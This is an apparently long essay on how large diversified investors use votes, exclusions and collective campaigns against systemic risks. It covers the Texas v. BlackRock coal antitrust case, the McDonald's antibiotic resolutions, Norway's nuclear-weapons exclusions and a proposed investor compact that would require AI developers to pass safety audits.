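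Representatives of 40 large investors, including Singapore's Temasek, the Danish pension fund PFA and the British insurer Legal & General, repeated the warning at the COP31 climate summit in Turkey in November 2026. According to Hedgeweek's *Pension funds warn climate change poses growing systemic risk to financial markets*, they described climate change as a growing threat to financial stability and asked for stronger government policy. The head of the Dutch central bank, Olaf Sleijpen, argued at the time that private investors can't manage the risk on their own. He estimated that early, coordinated action would cost about 0.5% of the world's economic output by 2030, compared with 1.3% if action were delayed by three years.

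### Texas v. BlackRock

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and two more states joined later. The states allege that the three managers bought large stakes in competing coal companies and agreed to press them all to produce less, which raised the price of coal and electricity. The managers' combined stake is between 25% and 34% in seven of the nine companies in the case.

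The states rely on two federal laws. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bans buying or using shares in a way that may substantially reduce competition. It exempts investors who buy shares solely as an investment and don't use them to substantially reduce competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The states claim that the managers made one agreement to reduce output and another to make coal companies disclose their future production, so that each company could see what its rivals planned.

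Their main economic evidence compares 2019 with 2022. The price of thermal coal, which power stations burn, rose by 25.5%, while the listed companies that mine it cut their output by 19.2%. The most awkward evidence for the defence comes from the Powder River Basin, a coal region in Wyoming and Montana, where the listed companies cut output by 18.2% while privately owned ones, in which the asset managers had no shares, raised theirs by 6.1%.

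The managers reply that the states chose a convenient starting year. Suppose the listed companies produced 100 units of thermal coal in 2019, 75 in 2020 (an invented figure) and 81 in 2022. Output fell by 19% between 2019 and 2022, but rose by 8% from 2020, when the pandemic reduced demand. Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc* reports that BlackRock also argues power stations had been buying less coal for years. In a statement to ThinkAdvisor (2025), BlackRock called the idea that coal companies conspired with their own shareholders "absurd".

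The managers' other holdings also seem to weaken the states' account of their financial motive. If higher coal prices move $1 billion from power companies to coal companies, a manager whose funds own 30% of both gains nothing for its clients. The states could answer that power companies pass the cost on to households, in which case the funds do gain.

Judge Jeremy Kernodle let nearly all of the case go ahead in August 2025. At that stage he had to assume that the states' allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether the managers had done anything wrong. He found no direct evidence of an agreement and called the question close, but he thought the managers' conduct and motives made one plausible. BlackRock and Vanguard had joined the net-zero initiative on the same day, and State Street followed within weeks. All three had made similar public statements and then voted against coal companies'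 directors or met their executives. Kernodle also pointed to a shared moral motive to fight climate change and a possible financial one.

Kernodle also ruled that the states must show that the alleged agreement harmed competition or could have done so. An agreement among competitors to cut output is automatically illegal (illegal *per se*). But an agreement among investors to press competitors to cut output was new to the courts, so he applied this more forgiving test, known as the "rule of reason".

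Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $29.5 million and to follow "passivity commitments" for five years. The Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* summarises these commitments. Vanguard may not advocate that any company take a particular course to reduce carbon emissions, and it had to leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, a large UN-backed investor network. Some terms apply well beyond climate. For example, Vanguard may not threaten to sell a company's shares to influence what the company does, so it presumably could not use that threat to get a company to test an AI model. It must also vote and engage with companies only to seek the best long-term returns for each fund's investors. Vanguard might still argue that avoiding a catastrophe serves that aim for a broad index fund, but it has few reasons to do so.

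State Street responded that the suit "remains baseless", according to Insurance Journal's *Vanguard Settles Collusion Suit for $29.5 Million* (2026). State Street and BlackRock have asked Kernodle to throw out the claims based on electricity bills, arguing that too many other businesses stand between a coal mine and a household's bill. A Michigan suit from the other side of politics failed for a similar reason in September 2026. The state had accused oil companies of conspiring to delay the move to clean energy, but a court wasn't convinced that this had directly caused consumers to overpay, as Drugmand (2026) reports in *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil*.

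As 2026 ends, the case against BlackRock and State Street is still pending, and no court has decided whether the alleged agreement existed or raised prices. Politics may affect the case before it reaches trial. The Texas attorney general's office leads the suit, and the Democrat Nathan Johnson won that office in November (Klibanoff 2026, *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*). Johnson could try to settle or drop Texas's claims, but the other states could continue without him. *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd 2026) reports that BlackRock has regained the favour of the state's Republican leaders while investing in data centres and gas plants.

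### Asking AI developers to slow down

In the earlier break-even calculation, rivals could undo most of the benefit of one developer's precaution, so investors would want every developer to slow down together. But the more developers an agreement covers, the more it resembles a cartel, which antitrust law treats most harshly because customers have nowhere else to go.

Whether joint investor pressure breaks antitrust law depends largely on what the investors agree to do. These are rough judgements about US law, which no court has applied to investors acting together on AI safety.

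| What investors do together | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby a government | Ask Congress to require safety tests before release | Very low |
| Share information about past failures | Compare reports of how safeguards broke down | Low |
| Recommend a voluntary standard | Publish a test that developers are free to ignore | Low |
| Obtain developers' future plans | Collect and circulate launch dates and computing plans | High |
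| Agree to press for less output | Promise each other to oppose directors until releases slow | High |
| Broker a pause among developers | Carry each developer's promise to its rivals | Very high |

Disclosing information about the past carries less antitrust risk because it does little to help companies coordinate what they will sell next. Kernodle allowed the disclosure claim to proceed because coal companies could allegedly have used the disclosures to work out each other's future production. A list of planned AI model releases would raise the same concern, even if investors wanted it only to check that developers had left enough time for testing.

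Standards have a better record in court. The American Petroleum Institute licensed its logo for equipment that met its quality standards. In a 1988 case, an appeals court found no automatic violation, since manufacturers could still sell equipment without the logo. Kernodle thought the climate groups were different because their members made commitments and their goals threatened the whole coal industry. A test of whether an AI model helps people make pathogens looks more like the logo program, as long as developers that skip the test can still release their models. If investors all promised to vote against the directors of developers that skipped it, the test would be less voluntary, but still easier to defend than a demand for fewer models, because a safe model could pass.

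An agreement to seek a six-month delay is much closer to the claim in *Texas v. BlackRock*. If investors go from one developer to the next collecting promises to wait, a court may find that the developers reached an agreement through their shareholders, which could be illegal *per se*. In a similar case that doesn't involve investors, consumers accuse Hess, Pioneer and other shale oil producers of agreeing to slow production. A federal judge has let the core of that case proceed, according to Law360's *Hess, Pioneer, Others Can't Duck Shale Oil Price-Fix Claims*.

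Good intentions wouldn't be much of a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price might design dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Defending an agreement to slow AI down on the ground that the race was dangerous sounds similar. Investors could argue that a safer model is a better product, but they would have to show a benefit to competition or customers, and saving the lives of people outside the market might not count.

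The two lines of US cases are also awkward for investors to satisfy together. After *Spence*, a retirement plan's committee must show that it voted for financial reasons. In *Texas v. BlackRock*, both moral and financial motives counted as signs of a conspiracy. A fund can most easily satisfy both courts by reaching its own decision, for its own documented financial reasons, without promising anything to other investors. Climate groups already stress this. The Net-Zero Asset Owner Alliance's *Addressing Climate Impacts* (2025) opens with an antitrust disclaimer stating that members make decisions unilaterally. But a fund that keeps its decision private can't assure other funds that they won't be acting alone.

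Small pension schemes face less antitrust risk than BlackRock because they don't own enough of any industry to affect competition by themselves. British schemes may also face less risk at home, where the competition authority published guidance in 2023 that treats agreements on climate change leniently. But the guidance doesn't cover AI safety, and a British scheme that joined a campaign to slow American developers could still be subject to American antitrust law.

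Lobbying avoids most of these problems. US courts have long protected competitors who jointly ask for a law, even one that would reduce competition. Developers who then obey the law haven't agreed to anything among themselves. A law that required every developer to test for six months would also stop rivals from using the delay to take customers, at least within the country that passed it.

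## Shareholder resolutions on antibiotic resistance at McDonald's

The Shareholder Commons, a US non-profit that represents the interests of diversified shareholders, made the universal owner's argument more directly at McDonald's than Engine No. 1 did at Exxon. Engine No. 1 won votes partly by arguing that better directors would make Exxon itself more valuable. The Shareholder Commons accepted that using fewer antibiotics on farms might cost the company money, but asked for the change because drug-resistant infections would damage the other companies that McDonald's shareholders own. None of the resolutions it backed won 20% of the vote.

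### How farms breed resistant bacteria

When a farmer gives cattle an antibiotic, most of the bacteria it targets die, but a few may carry a gene that protects them. With their competitors gone, the survivors multiply, and they can pass the gene to other bacteria. Every dose carries some of this risk, and many farmers add to it by giving antibiotics to healthy animals to prevent disease, which spreads quickly in crowded sheds and feedlots. Resistant bacteria can then reach people, for instance on undercooked meat, and a drug that doctors rely on may fail.

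A study in *The Lancet*, cited in The Shareholder Commons' *Balancing Public Health and Financial Returns*, estimated that antibiotic resistance directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. In 2017 the World Bank projected that resistance could cut the world's economic output by up to 3.8% by 2050. The resolutions also mention $100 trillion in lost output by 2050, which is a worst-case figure. Resistance is therefore a system-level risk, though far below Kemp and colleagues' threshold for a global catastrophe. These estimates include resistance caused by overusing antibiotics in people, so farms account for only part of the damage.

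McDonald's matters because it buys more beef than any other company in the United States. The Shareholder Commons pointed out in 2024 that cattle and pigs receive 84% of the medically important antibiotics sold for American livestock, and chickens only 2%. "Medically important" means that doctors use the same kinds of drug on people.

### From a report to a change in policy

The campaign began in 2021, when Trinity College, Cambridge and the French asset manager Amundi joined The Shareholder Commons (2021) in asking McDonald's to study the public health costs of antibiotics in its supply chain and how those costs affect shareholders who depend on a healthy stock market. The proposal won 11.94% of the vote, according to *Report on Antibiotics and Public Health Costs at McDonald's Corporation*, an entry in the resolution database of the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI).

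In 2022, Trinity submitted another proposal, asking McDonald's to report on how its focus on its own finances contributes to those health costs, and how this might affect diversified shareholders' returns. According to Tooher's *L&G turns up heat on McDonald's over antibiotics in beef*, the proposal's supporters included the investor Carl Icahn, the advisory firm PIRC, and Legal & General, one of the company's 20 largest shareholders. The proposal received 13.38% of the vote.

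McDonald's could have met either request without changing its contracts with meat suppliers. In 2023 the Australian pension fund HESTA, represented by The Shareholder Commons, went much further and asked McDonald's to comply with the World Health Organization's (WHO) guidelines throughout its supply chains. This would mean ending the routine use of antibiotics to speed growth or prevent illness in healthy animals. The Shareholder Commons listed Amundi and Legal & General as co-filers.

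Shareholders voted on a second antibiotic resolution at the same meeting. The Benedictine Sisters of Boerne, Texas, and the fund manager Green Century asked McDonald's to phase out preventive antibiotic use in beef and pork, with timelines and outside checks. They made the more conventional argument that McDonald's could damage its reputation and lose customers who want meat raised with fewer antibiotics.

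| Year | Request | Filed by | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Study of health costs and their effect on diversified shareholders | The Shareholder Commons, Trinity College, Amundi | 11.9% |
| 2022 | Report on costs to diversified shareholders | Trinity College | 13.4% |
| 2023 | Compliance with WHO guidelines | HESTA, Legal & General, Amundi | 18.7% |
| 2023 | Phase-out of preventive use in beef and pork | Benedictine Sisters, Green Century | 16.6% |
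| 2024 | The same phase-out | Benedictine Sisters | 15.2% |

The two votes in 2023 come closest to testing the portfolio argument. The resolution based on shareholders' other holdings received about two percentage points more support than the one based on the company's own interests. This is weak evidence for the argument, because the requests differed and HESTA had the support of a bigger asset manager, but the argument doesn't seem to have put investors off.

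The Shareholder Commons then urged shareholders to vote against Chris Kempczinski, the company's chair and chief executive. PRI records that 90.39% supported him, down from 99.3% in 2023 (McDonald's *Form 8-K*, 2023). Antibiotics may explain little of the drop, because some investors oppose anyone who holds both jobs.

### The company's reply

McDonald's answered the 2022 resolution by suggesting that public health experts were better placed to study public health. The Shareholder Commons replied that it already had such studies. It wanted to know how the company weighed its own profits against its shareholders' other investments, and only McDonald's could explain that.

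In McDonald's *2023 Proxy Statement* (2023), the board called both of that year's resolutions unnecessary and duplicative. It gave them largely the same answer, although only HESTA's was about diversified portfolios. The board maintained that its policies already aligned with the WHO guidelines, and described its progress on each kind of meat:

- Chicken suppliers in the United States and Europe had stopped using the antibiotics that the WHO considers most critical for people. Other markets covered by the policy were due to follow by 2027.
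- For beef, the company had set "responsible use" targets in ten markets.
- For pork, it planned to introduce a policy later in 2023.

The claim of alignment overstated how closely the policies matched the WHO guidelines. The beef policy let a vet approve preventive use when there was a high risk of a particularly infectious disease. But the WHO guideline that The Shareholder Commons quotes calls for "complete restriction" of the use of medically important drugs to prevent disease that has not yet been diagnosed. McDonald's had no finished pork policy to compare with the guidelines.

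Yum! Brands, which owns KFC and Taco Bell, handled a similar proposal differently. In 2021 it agreed to disclose the wider costs of antibiotic use, and The Shareholder Commons withdrew the proposal before a vote. In an unusually frank report, Yum described a problem of "individual costs and widely distributed societal benefits" and warned that a company might struggle to cut antibiotic use while keeping its prices competitive. Universal owners make nearly the same argument. But Yum had promised only disclosure, and it concluded that governments and companies needed to work on the problem together.

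### What McDonald's changed

The highest vote came in 2017, before The Shareholder Commons was involved. A resolution to ban non-therapeutic antibiotics in the company's meat supply won 29.7% of the vote, according to ICCR's *High vote at McDonald's annual meeting underscores need to curb antibiotics use* (2017). The next year McDonald's promised to set targets for reducing antibiotics in most of its beef by the end of 2020. Shareholder pressure may well have contributed to this, though health campaigners and customers were also asking for change.

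McDonald's missed its deadline for antibiotic reduction targets, and in March 2022 it replaced the planned targets with targets for "responsible use", as the Benedictine Sisters complained in the resolution reproduced by PRI. A farm could meet a "responsible use" target without using fewer antibiotics. The board still called an overall reduction "an intended outcome".

There is therefore little evidence that the later votes achieved much. McDonald's weakened its beef commitment during the campaign, and its chicken policy dates from 2017. In 2021, the year of the first Shareholder Commons resolution, the company set up a group to write a pork policy, but it had already promised in 2018 to write policies for each kind of meat. Shareholders can more plausibly be credited with Yum's report, which came from a negotiation.

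### Why most diversified investors voted no

Index managers, whose clients are about as diversified as investors can be, are among the largest owners of McDonald's. Boardroom Alpha's *Mcdonalds Corp* shows that in 2026 Vanguard held about 9% of the shares, BlackRock 6% and State Street 5%. *Investors condemned for opposing move to make meat suppliers cut antibiotics use* (Speare-Cole, 2024) reports, citing research by ShareAction, that BlackRock, Goldman Sachs, JP Morgan and Morgan Stanley all opposed the 2023 resolutions. If BlackRock had instead voted for HESTA's resolution with its 2026 holding of about 44 million shares, support would have risen from 18.7% to about 27%.

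All the investors that posted their reasons in PRI's database supported the resolutions, but most didn't use the portfolio argument. The Italian manager Anima told PRI that McDonald's faced risks from changing consumer tastes, reputational damage and future regulation. Wesleyan, a British insurer, mentioned the risk to the company and to society. Legal & General came closer to the portfolio argument in 2022, telling PRI it was concerned about the "systemic implications" for global health. Only AP7, a Swedish state pension fund, wrote that the change would protect diversified investors.

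The reasons for voting no are less well documented, but several are plausible. One is doubt that a single company makes a difference. Suppose compliance permanently cut the value of McDonald's, about $200 billion, by 2% (an invented figure), or $4 billion. That is less than 0.003% of the $150 trillion value of the world's listed companies. If resistance would otherwise lower share prices by 3.8%, in line with the World Bank's projection for output, a fund that held all listed companies in proportion to their value would break even if McDonald's prevented 1/1,400 of that loss.

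That might be achievable for such a large buyer of beef, but nobody has shown that it is. Ranchers could send untreated cattle to McDonald's and treated cattle to other buyers, leaving total antibiotic use unchanged. Something like this already happens with chicken. The Shareholder Commons notes that Tyson Foods, a major McDonald's supplier, sells birds treated with antibiotics through a separate channel rather than under its main retail brand. But Tyson also reported that it raised 97% of its chickens in 2020 without the kinds of antibiotics used in human medicine. An industry can change if enough buyers want it to, though one buyer may not be able to change it alone.

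Asset managers also tend to leave operating decisions to the company. BlackRock writes in its *2023 investment stewardship voting spotlight* that it "cannot – and does not try to – direct a company's strategy". ShareAction's *Voting Matters 2023* found that asset managers were more willing to support requests for disclosure than requests for action, and that many rejected resolutions on fossil fuel financing as "too prescriptive".

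Some of the other votes at McDonald's in 2023 fit this pattern. A request for a report on lobbying received slightly more votes for than against, and one for disclosure on poultry welfare received about 39% support. But deference doesn't explain why the 2021 and 2022 requests for a report on antibiotics did worse than the 2023 request for action. Perhaps investors thought McDonald's was the wrong company to write a study of stock market returns. They may also have seen little use in asking a board to explain how its pursuit of profit hurts its own shareholders.

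Legal caution probably played a part too, though managers have little reason to publicise it. The 2021 resolution itself stated that directors of an ordinary Delaware company must put shareholders' returns first when they conflict with other people's interests. It suggested that McDonald's could become a public benefit corporation, whose directors may balance the two. A Delaware court later made clear in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* that these are returns on the company's own shares. A manager could agree with HESTA's argument and still doubt that the board was allowed to act on it. Since *Spence*, retirement plans covered by ERISA have had another reason to avoid votes that lower a company's profits.

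Some investors may have wanted governments to handle antibiotic resistance, a position Yum partly took in its report, because a rule could cover every farm and restaurant chain at once. This is a good argument for regulation but a weaker one for voting against the resolutions, since a shareholder can support both regulation and a resolution.

Savers themselves seem to have been much keener. In April 2024, the pension provider PensionBee surveyed 1,000 people in the UK with private pensions, and 74% supported that year's resolution (White, 2024, *Pension savers far from loving it after McDonald's rejects antibiotics resolution*). This was an opinion poll, not a binding vote like the Dutch pension fund's, but the gap between 74% and 15% is still very large.

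### Voting guidelines for diversified portfolios

A pension fund with shares in 5,000 companies can't study every resolution, so many funds buy research and voting recommendations from proxy advisers such as ISS and Glass Lewis. If an adviser judges each resolution by its effect on the company concerned, a fund that follows the advice will ignore the effect on its other holdings without having decided to.

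The Shareholder Commons has tried to change this with two Cambridge groups, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Intellectual Forum at Jesus College. According to Jesus College's *Universal Ownership Active Consultation*, the three planned to submit a consultation to proxy advisers and others to encourage them to offer services designed for universal owners. A fund could then choose voting guidelines that protect its whole portfolio. For instance, a guideline might recommend voting against the chair of any large meat buyer that doesn't follow the WHO guidelines, much as The Shareholder Commons recommended in Kempczinski's case.

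Such guidelines would most help funds that agree with the argument but have too few staff to apply it. They would also let trustees adopt a written policy, with financial reasons, before a vote comes up. But someone would still have to estimate whether each recommended vote is worth its cost, and the evidence for such an estimate was missing at McDonald's. The guidelines also would not bind managers such as BlackRock, which have their own voting policies.

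The ballot at McDonald's May 2026 meeting no longer included a proposal on antibiotics. Shareholders voted on two proposals from other shareholders, one for an independent chair and one on shareholders' right to act without a meeting.

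## Withholding capital from nuclear weapons makers, and a proposed compact for AI

An investor that keeps losing shareholder votes can refuse to hold the company's shares. Nuclear weapons were the first global catastrophic risk that led large funds to do this. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has had rules for excluding companies since 2004, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Ethical guidelines*. It has excluded makers of nuclear weapons for most of that time, but a government committee now wants to let it invest in many of them again. Alex Friedman, who co-founded the data company Novata, has proposed that pension funds and sovereign wealth funds withhold money from AI companies that don't meet safety standards.

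### Which companies, and how much money

The Norwegian rules cover companies that make nuclear weapons or key components for them, a group that includes much of the Western defence industry. *Argumentasjonsnotat 2025* (2025), a briefing by Norwegian campaigners, lists Boeing, Airbus and BAE Systems, along with engineering firms such as Fluor and Jacobs. Reuters' *Norway wealth fund may invest in top defence firms after 21-year ban* counts 14 barred defence companies, together worth about $1 trillion.

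ABP, the pension fund for Dutch government and education workers, followed in January 2018, announcing that it would sell its holdings in tobacco and nuclear weapons companies, worth about €3.3 billion. Its criteria for excluding a product included that it harms people by its nature, that shareholders can't change that, and that the world would lose nothing if it disappeared. AI would clearly not meet the last criterion, because even people who fear it expect it to produce new medicines.

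Kemp and colleagues count 24 institutions with comprehensive bans on nuclear weapons makers, including these two, with about $1.5 trillion between them. Many more institutions still invest in these companies. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and the Dutch peace organisation PAX counted 287 financial institutions that held $477 billion of shares and bonds in 24 producers in 2023. Most of these producers also make other things, such as airliners, so only part of that money supports nuclear weapons.

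The exclusion has cost the funds little. The 14 companies make up about 0.7% of the world's $150 trillion of listed shares. If they beat the rest of the market by 20 percentage points in a year, a fund without them would trail the whole market by 0.13 points. With AI companies at 15% of the market, a fund that excluded them would trail by 3 points under the same assumption, which a pension fund's members would notice.

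### Norway reconsiders

Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Ethical Recommendations* reports that the previous official review of the Norwegian rules, in 2020, proposed extending the ban to delivery platforms, such as submarines built to carry nuclear missiles. Then Russia invaded Ukraine, European governments began to rearm, and Donald Trump cast doubt on whether the United States would defend Europe.

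The immediate cause of the new review was the war in Gaza. Wergeland and Lydersen (2026) recount in *Ny rapport om oljefond-etikk* how the fund's Israeli investments became an issue in the 2025 election campaign. That August the fund sold out of five Israeli companies and the American manufacturer Caterpillar, whose bulldozers had demolished houses in Gaza, and the US government objected strongly. In November the Norwegian parliament asked for a review, and the fund's Council on Ethics lost its power to recommend exclusions during the review.

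Part of the reason was that, as IPE reported, the old rules risked forcing the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings. Excluding a few arms makers had never made it harder for the fund to remain a global index fund, but according to the committee's mandate, being unable to invest in the world's largest companies would.

The Norwegian government's *Interim ethical guidelines for the Government Pension Fund Global* still allow a company to be singled out over nuclear weapons, but only for "potential ownership activities". The council's new risk assessments are also secret, according to the Norwegian government's *The Council’s activities, 2015–2025*. This matters for an exclusion policy because a confidential letter brings a company little public shame.

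The committee, chaired by the former central bank governor Svein Gjedrem, reported on October 15, 2026. It would keep the nuclear ban but exempt companies based in countries that

- have nuclear weapons,
- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and
- are allied with Norway.

In practice this means the United States, Britain and France. According to NHH's *Norges Bank could take on greater responsibility for Oil Fund ethics* (2026), the central bank, which runs the fund, would normally have to try to influence a company before excluding it. *Vil ikke skjerpe oljefondets klimakrav* (Tveitdal, 2026) reports that the committee would also let economic considerations override ethical ones. The committee does want the fund to keep publishing which companies it excludes and why.

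Gjedrem defended the exemption on moral grounds, saying that making nuclear weapons within the treaty is ethical because they protect Norway (ICAN's *Norwegian review recommends opening wealth fund to nuclear weapons producers*). The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, who used to lead NATO, called it "a paradox" that Norway relies on NATO's nuclear deterrent while its fund can't invest in the companies that supply it. Raymond Johansen, a former mayor of Oslo from Stoltenberg's own party, replied that anyone who sees nuclear weapons as an investment opportunity hasn't understood the risk (News in English's *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (2026)).

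The two sides disagree about whether Western nuclear weapons make a catastrophe more or less likely, which financial analysis can't settle. If deterrence prevents a war between great powers, a fund that wants to avoid catastrophe has no reason to shun the companies that maintain it, but the ban makes sense if the greater danger is an accident or escalation.

Neither side's position depends much on money. If the fund bought 1% of each of the 14 companies, it would spend $10 billion, about 0.5% of its assets, and the cash would go to whoever sold the shares. NATO would gain almost nothing financially, just as it lost almost nothing from the ban.

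The government will consult the public before it makes a proposal to parliament. The governing Labour Party needs the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, and both oppose the change, so the ban may survive.

### The case for refusing to finance catastrophe

In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp and colleagues argue that a small number of investor-owned companies contribute heavily to global catastrophic risks. Fewer than 30 private companies maintain and develop nuclear weapons systems. Companies also ran 39 of the 72 projects to build human-level AI identified in a survey the chapter cites.

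The chapter's moral argument is that investors shouldn't profit from endangering other people. The argument is strongest for universities, churches and other institutions that expect to exist forever, since they would be funding something that might end them. Kemp and colleagues therefore want all institutional investors to adopt a "Financial Hippocratic Oath" not to contribute to global risks. They also want investors that hold assets across the whole economy, or hope to last forever, to use their investments to reduce such risks.

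This moral objection differs from the universal owner's argument. A small endowment with 0.0001% of an arms maker can think that owning the stake is wrong, even if it can't claim that selling it will protect the rest of its portfolio. A British trustee could use the two-part test to act on that objection, though more easily for nuclear weapons than for AI. An American plan covered by ERISA would need a financial reason.

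Kemp and colleagues also ask when investor campaigns work. They look for a clear culprit, a safer alternative to invest in, an organised campaign, and leverage over the companies. Their ratings of investors' leverage, which are judgements rather than measurements, are high for climate change and medium for nuclear weapons and advanced AI. With AI, it isn't obvious whom to punish, because the developers of dangerous systems also do much of the safety research.

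For such technologies, they suggest that investors talk to companies first. Investors would draw up watchlists of companies that might build something dangerous and of customers likely to misuse it, then agree guidelines with the companies and put pressure on those that refuse. The proposal cites Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon drone programme, as evidence that technology companies respond to pressure. But Google's own staff led the protest against the project, and in February 2025 the company dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

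### Why exclusion barely raises the cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return it must offer investors to raise money. If enough investors refuse to buy its shares, the price falls until it is low enough to attract others. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, and some projects are no longer worth funding.

In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), the economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much divestment changes the targeted companies' cost of capital. They found that existing sustainable investment in the United States changed it by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. To change it by a full percentage point, investors who shun these companies would have to own more than 80% of all investable wealth.

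The effect depends on how much money stays away, how large the target is, and how closely its returns follow the rest of the market. A simplified version, for companies about as volatile as the market, is

extra return = *m* × *s* × (1 − *ρ*²) × *φ* / (1 − *φ*),

where *m* is the return that shares earn above safe assets (say 5 percentage points), *s* is the targeted companies' share of the market, *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and those of other companies (say 0.7), and *φ* is the proportion of wealth that excludes them.

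If investors with 10% of all wealth exclude the 14 defence companies, everyone else has to raise the companies' weight in their portfolios from 0.67% to 0.74%. That makes their portfolios slightly less diversified, so they want a very slightly higher return for holding the extra shares.

| Wealth that excludes the companies | Extra return, 14 defence companies | Extra return, all AI companies (15% of the market) |
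|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 points | 0.04 points |
| 50% | 0.02 points | 0.4 points |
| 90% | 0.15 points | 3.4 points |

At 10%, a defence company that raised $10 billion in new shares would pay about $190,000 more a year. Excluding the whole AI industry would have a larger effect because the remaining investors would have to hold much more of it, but few funds could afford to leave out 15% of the market.

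Some evidence points to larger effects. In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares had returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares, and argued that this was partly because many institutions avoided them. Later research attributed much of the gap to other features of these companies, such as high and steady profits. Still, the formula assumes that the remaining investors can easily buy more, which isn't always true when a private company needs $10 billion by next month.

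A higher cost of capital could also do harm. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that polluting companies tended to pollute more when their financing became more expensive, perhaps because cleaner methods take years to pay off. An AI developer short of cash might similarly release a model early to earn revenue or cut safety research that brings in none.

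### Stigma and new laws

The stigma that Kemp and colleagues hope for works slowly. If respected funds treat an industry as shameful, talented people may avoid working in it and politicians may find it easier to regulate.

Their best examples are landmines and cluster munitions, where investors' exclusions were part of wider campaigns that led to international bans. In 2016 the American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs, although the United States had never joined the treaty against them. Textron blamed falling orders and the political difficulty of getting exports approved, months after the US government had blocked a shipment to Saudi Arabia. This fits the theory that stigma works through governments, but it doesn't show how much investors added to the stigma, and reports of civilian deaths in Yemen may have mattered far more.

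Nuclear weapons are a harder target because their only customers are governments that want them. ICAN (2026) told the Gjedrem committee that it had worked with the financial sector since 2013 to get companies to end their involvement in nuclear weapons. Since then, the United Nations has adopted a treaty banning the weapons, but none of the countries that have them has joined, and all are modernising their arsenals. The weapons might have attracted even more money without the campaign, but there is no good way to check.

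Norway's review also shows a weakness of relying on stigma. When a well-known fund ends an exclusion, it may signal that the industry has become respectable again. Gjedrem made this explicit when he called producing nuclear weapons ethical. A legal ban on the weapons would have been harder for a government to reverse.

### Selling against voting

Investors who sell their shares also give up the votes attached to them. Berk and van Binsbergen conclude that investors with social aims should buy shares and use their votes instead. In *Exit versus Voice* (2022), the economists Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. When most shareholders care even slightly about other people, a majority vote can make a company do what is best for society. Selling is less reliable because it works only to the extent that people will sacrifice their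 own returns, while others gain by buying the cheaper shares.

The usual reply is that a pension fund gives up almost no voting power by selling its shares in a company whose founder controls most of the votes. Threatening to sell may even make private meetings more productive, since the founder may still dislike bad publicity. Kemp and colleagues would use votes and meetings as long as a company can reasonably be expected to change within five to ten years, and escalate otherwise. They note that many arms makers could survive without nuclear contracts. A frontier AI developer could not survive if it stopped training powerful models, but it could accept an outside safety test without changing its business.

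An investor can also combine the two by voting its existing shares and refusing to buy new shares or bonds. Friedman's proposal could work this way, although he doesn't say whether members should sell what they already own.

### Friedman's capital compact

Friedman sets out his plan in *The Pope has moral power but won't set the global agenda*, a 2026 Irish Examiner article. He thinks governments are too busy competing to regulate AI together, and companies can't restrain themselves while their rivals race ahead. Large asset owners, by contrast, lose money from a disaster anywhere, so he wants enough of them to make existential risk a binding category in how they invest.

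The compact would start with a group of sovereign wealth funds, public pension funds and foundation endowments. It would then work roughly as follows:

1. Members agree on a core set of metrics.
2. Every asset manager that handles their money has to report on those metrics.
3. Each member adds up the results across its whole portfolio and sends them to a neutral non-profit that the members have set up.
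4. The non-profit removes the names, combines the data and publishes benchmarks.
5. Each member publishes its own results and how they have changed. Above certain thresholds, someone independent has to verify them.
6. Companies in high-risk fields must pass independent safety audits to get members' capital.

Friedman doesn't name the metrics or thresholds, and the choice of these would largely determine whether the plan reduced any danger. Suppose the main metric is the proportion of a fund invested in AI developers that have had no outside audit. A $100 billion pension fund has $3 billion in such companies, or 3%, while the benchmark is 1.5%. It can press the developers to accept audits, which might take years, or sell half of the shares within a week. Selling would bring the fund to the benchmark, but the models would be just as dangerous as before, and the threat to the fund's other $97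 billion would remain the same.

A better metric would describe the developers instead of the portfolio. For example, it might record how many of a fund's AI companies let outsiders test their latest model before release, and how the fund voted when a company refused. A fund would get credit for changing a company but not for selling its shares. The data would be easy to collect, since there are only a few frontier developers. A benchmark may not be necessary, though, because one published list of audited developers would give every fund most of the information it needed.

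Friedman's business, Novata, helps private companies and their investors collect and report sustainability data. This gives him relevant experience, but also a possible commercial interest in every asset manager having to report more.

### How far the precedents go

Friedman offers three precedents, each of which covers only a part of the plan.

The Sullivan Principles come closest to his idea of conditions on companies. Leon Sullivan, an American minister on the board of General Motors, wrote them in 1977 for American companies operating in South Africa under apartheid. Companies that signed promised to desegregate their workplaces and pay workers equally, and a consulting firm graded their progress each year. Many institutional investors used the grades to decide which companies' shares they could keep. Conditions improved at some companies, but apartheid continued, and in 1987 Sullivan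 gave up on the principles and called for companies to leave South Africa. The equivalent for AI would be developers passing every audit while continuing to race each other.

South Africa also offers a better example of financial pressure than the one Friedman chose. In 1985 Chase Manhattan and other foreign banks refused to renew short-term loans, and the country had to suspend repayments on much of its foreign debt. By contrast, a study by Siew Hong Teoh, Ivo Welch and Paul Wazzan (1999) found that shareholder divestment had little visible effect on the value of the companies or on South African markets. The banks had leverage because South Africa needed their money within months and couldn't get it elsewhere.

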